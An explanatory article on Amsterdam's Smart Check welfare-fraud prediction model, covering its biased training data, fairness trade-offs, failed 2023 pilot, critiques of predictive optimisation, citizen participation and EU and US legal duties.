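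The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 facts, including assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. The city admitted that staff interpreted the "investigation-worthy" label subjectively. More than half of the training cases also carried that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model learned from a group with a far higher share of flagged cases than the applicants it would assess.

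Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
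| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Judging by the figures, experts considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others worth investigating. When those rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise all such measures at once.

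The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants whose cases had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse for applicants whose cases had not been worth investigating. This removed most of the gap by nationality, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

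The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

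The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but Lighthouse found no simple explanation for the reversed bias, which may partly have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap that large would arise about one time in six even if it treated both groups alike. Lighthouse also reports that the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications, although the joint investigation describes a human reviewing each application as well. A longer pilot with both methods side by side would have given a clearer answer, and the project manager wanted another 12 months.

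Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The decision was reasonable even though some of the evidence was weak. The model had met neither of its aims, which were to reduce needless investigations and to avoid bias, and more testing would have exposed more applicants to mistakes.

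But Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. In a draft letter to councillors, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, the city says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. A second reader may catch individual mistakes, but to find a pattern across thousands of applications, the city would have to keep measuring caseworkers' errors by group, as it did when it built the model.

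### The case against predicting individuals

Some of Smart Check's critics thought that no amount of testing could have made it acceptable. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a general version of this argument. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. For eight prominent examples, including systems for bail, child protection and student dropout, it compares the developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency with a set of objections.

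Some of the objections have already come up: a prediction doesn't show what would help, the label may differ from the real goal, and people may game the score. The people in the training data may also differ from those the system later scores, as they did in Amsterdam, and even with good data, much of what happens to people is unpredictable. Adjusting the model can't remove differences between groups that come from unequal conditions outside it. Finally, people find it hard to contest a score.

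Wang, Kapoor and their co-authors argue that all of these objections applied to each of their eight cases, and that engineers can't easily remove them by redesigning the system. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, so that the people it affects don't have to prove harm afterwards.

One argument for using a system is that someone will make these decisions anyway. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked the journalists in Amsterdam, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Caseworkers also make predictions, often from less information, and Amsterdam's were biased. In the Colorado trial, child-protection teams that could see a risk score seem to have made better choices than teams that couldn't.

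An applicant can argue with a caseworker, and a colleague may judge the same case differently, while a model repeats its mistake in every similar case. That is a reason for more caution with models, but it doesn't make caseworkers accurate. Simple rules aren't automatically safer either. Amsterdam used to assess applicants with a "Fraud Scorecard" that was easy to understand but openly penalised people by counting education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

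The argument against prediction is strongest when an agency has a better alternative than unaided judgement. In Wisconsin, the alternative might have been to direct money to a few schools, and in Germany, to use a one-page decision tree and add more places. The argument is weaker in child protection, where somebody has to decide today which reports to investigate. In both situations, an agency can respect the burden of proof by testing its model against both the best simple alternative and its current practice.

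### Who sets the goal

The people Smart Check was meant to assess had objected before the city tested it. City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should drop it. The council argued that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

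The arithmetic supports part of that objection. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A system that flagged 70 and caught every fraudster would still send 40 honest applicants to an investigator. But the city was also looking for innocent mistakes that could leave people in debt, and those mistakes are more common than fraud.

The council's advice did lead the city to reduce the number of facts the system used and to drop age. Open Research Amsterdam describes the council's contribution as "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". But the council's main advice was to stop, and the city went ahead anyway. Elected city councillors had little say either, since officials informed them only in the month the pilot was due to launch.

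By the standard of Ekstrand and colleagues, this was consultation rather than co-design. Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where trade unions wanted workers to have some influence over the technology in their workplaces. Its central idea is that users share power over decisions. In ordinary product testing, users can only react to someone else's design, and only in the ways the test allows. A jobseeker in an A/B test can click or not click, but can't suggest that the service do something else.

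Changing a system's goal could matter much more than changing its inputs. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Bias tests on Smart Check would not have led the city to this idea. Such a system could use similar records and methods, and someone wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

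Co-design has limits. A panel of current recipients may not represent people who never applied, and different groups can want incompatible things. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that the staff who make the final decisions may ignore predictions built around social preferences they don't share. A survey of the general public, like the one GetCalFresh used, falls well short of co-design. There is little evidence on whether co-designed systems produce better outcomes.

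Participants also depend on the agency to keep listening. In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council. The decision, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), cites as its reason an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. The rules for a successor council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) exclude former members of the old one. This may be an ordinary term limit, but it also means the people who had learned most about the project can't join the new council.

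### Legal duties in December 2026

European data protection law already covers systems like Smart Check. As Universiteit Leiden explains, using personal data to decide which welfare applications need extra checks easily counts as profiling. If profiling is likely to create a high risk for people, the agency has to assess beforehand what the risks are and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The Participation Council's objection about the 3% belongs in that assessment.

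The law also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Amsterdam stated in its register entry that there was no automated decision-making, since one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided. Those human steps may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling applies to systems that only select people for checks.

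The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them, and many used in recruitment, including to target job adverts. Systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The current dates are:

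| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including public benefits and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities to bring older high-risk systems into line |

Under the EU AI Act, developers will have to manage risks, check data quality, document the system and make human oversight possible. A public body that uses such a system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs and tell the people it affects. An agency that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did, will have both sets of duties. The Act's ban on some forms of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

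Passing a statistical fairness test doesn't settle whether a system is lawful. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where such tests overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Enforcement also depends on people being able to find out what an agency is doing. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline for replying. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last edited in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better detection among its advantages.

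The United States has no equivalent general law. Since the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, constitutional due process has required a hearing before an agency cuts off welfare payments, whether a person or a computer made the decision. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave federal agencies until April 2026 to either stop using their "high-impact" AI or test and monitor it, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind states, so it would not have applied to Wisconsin's dropout scores.
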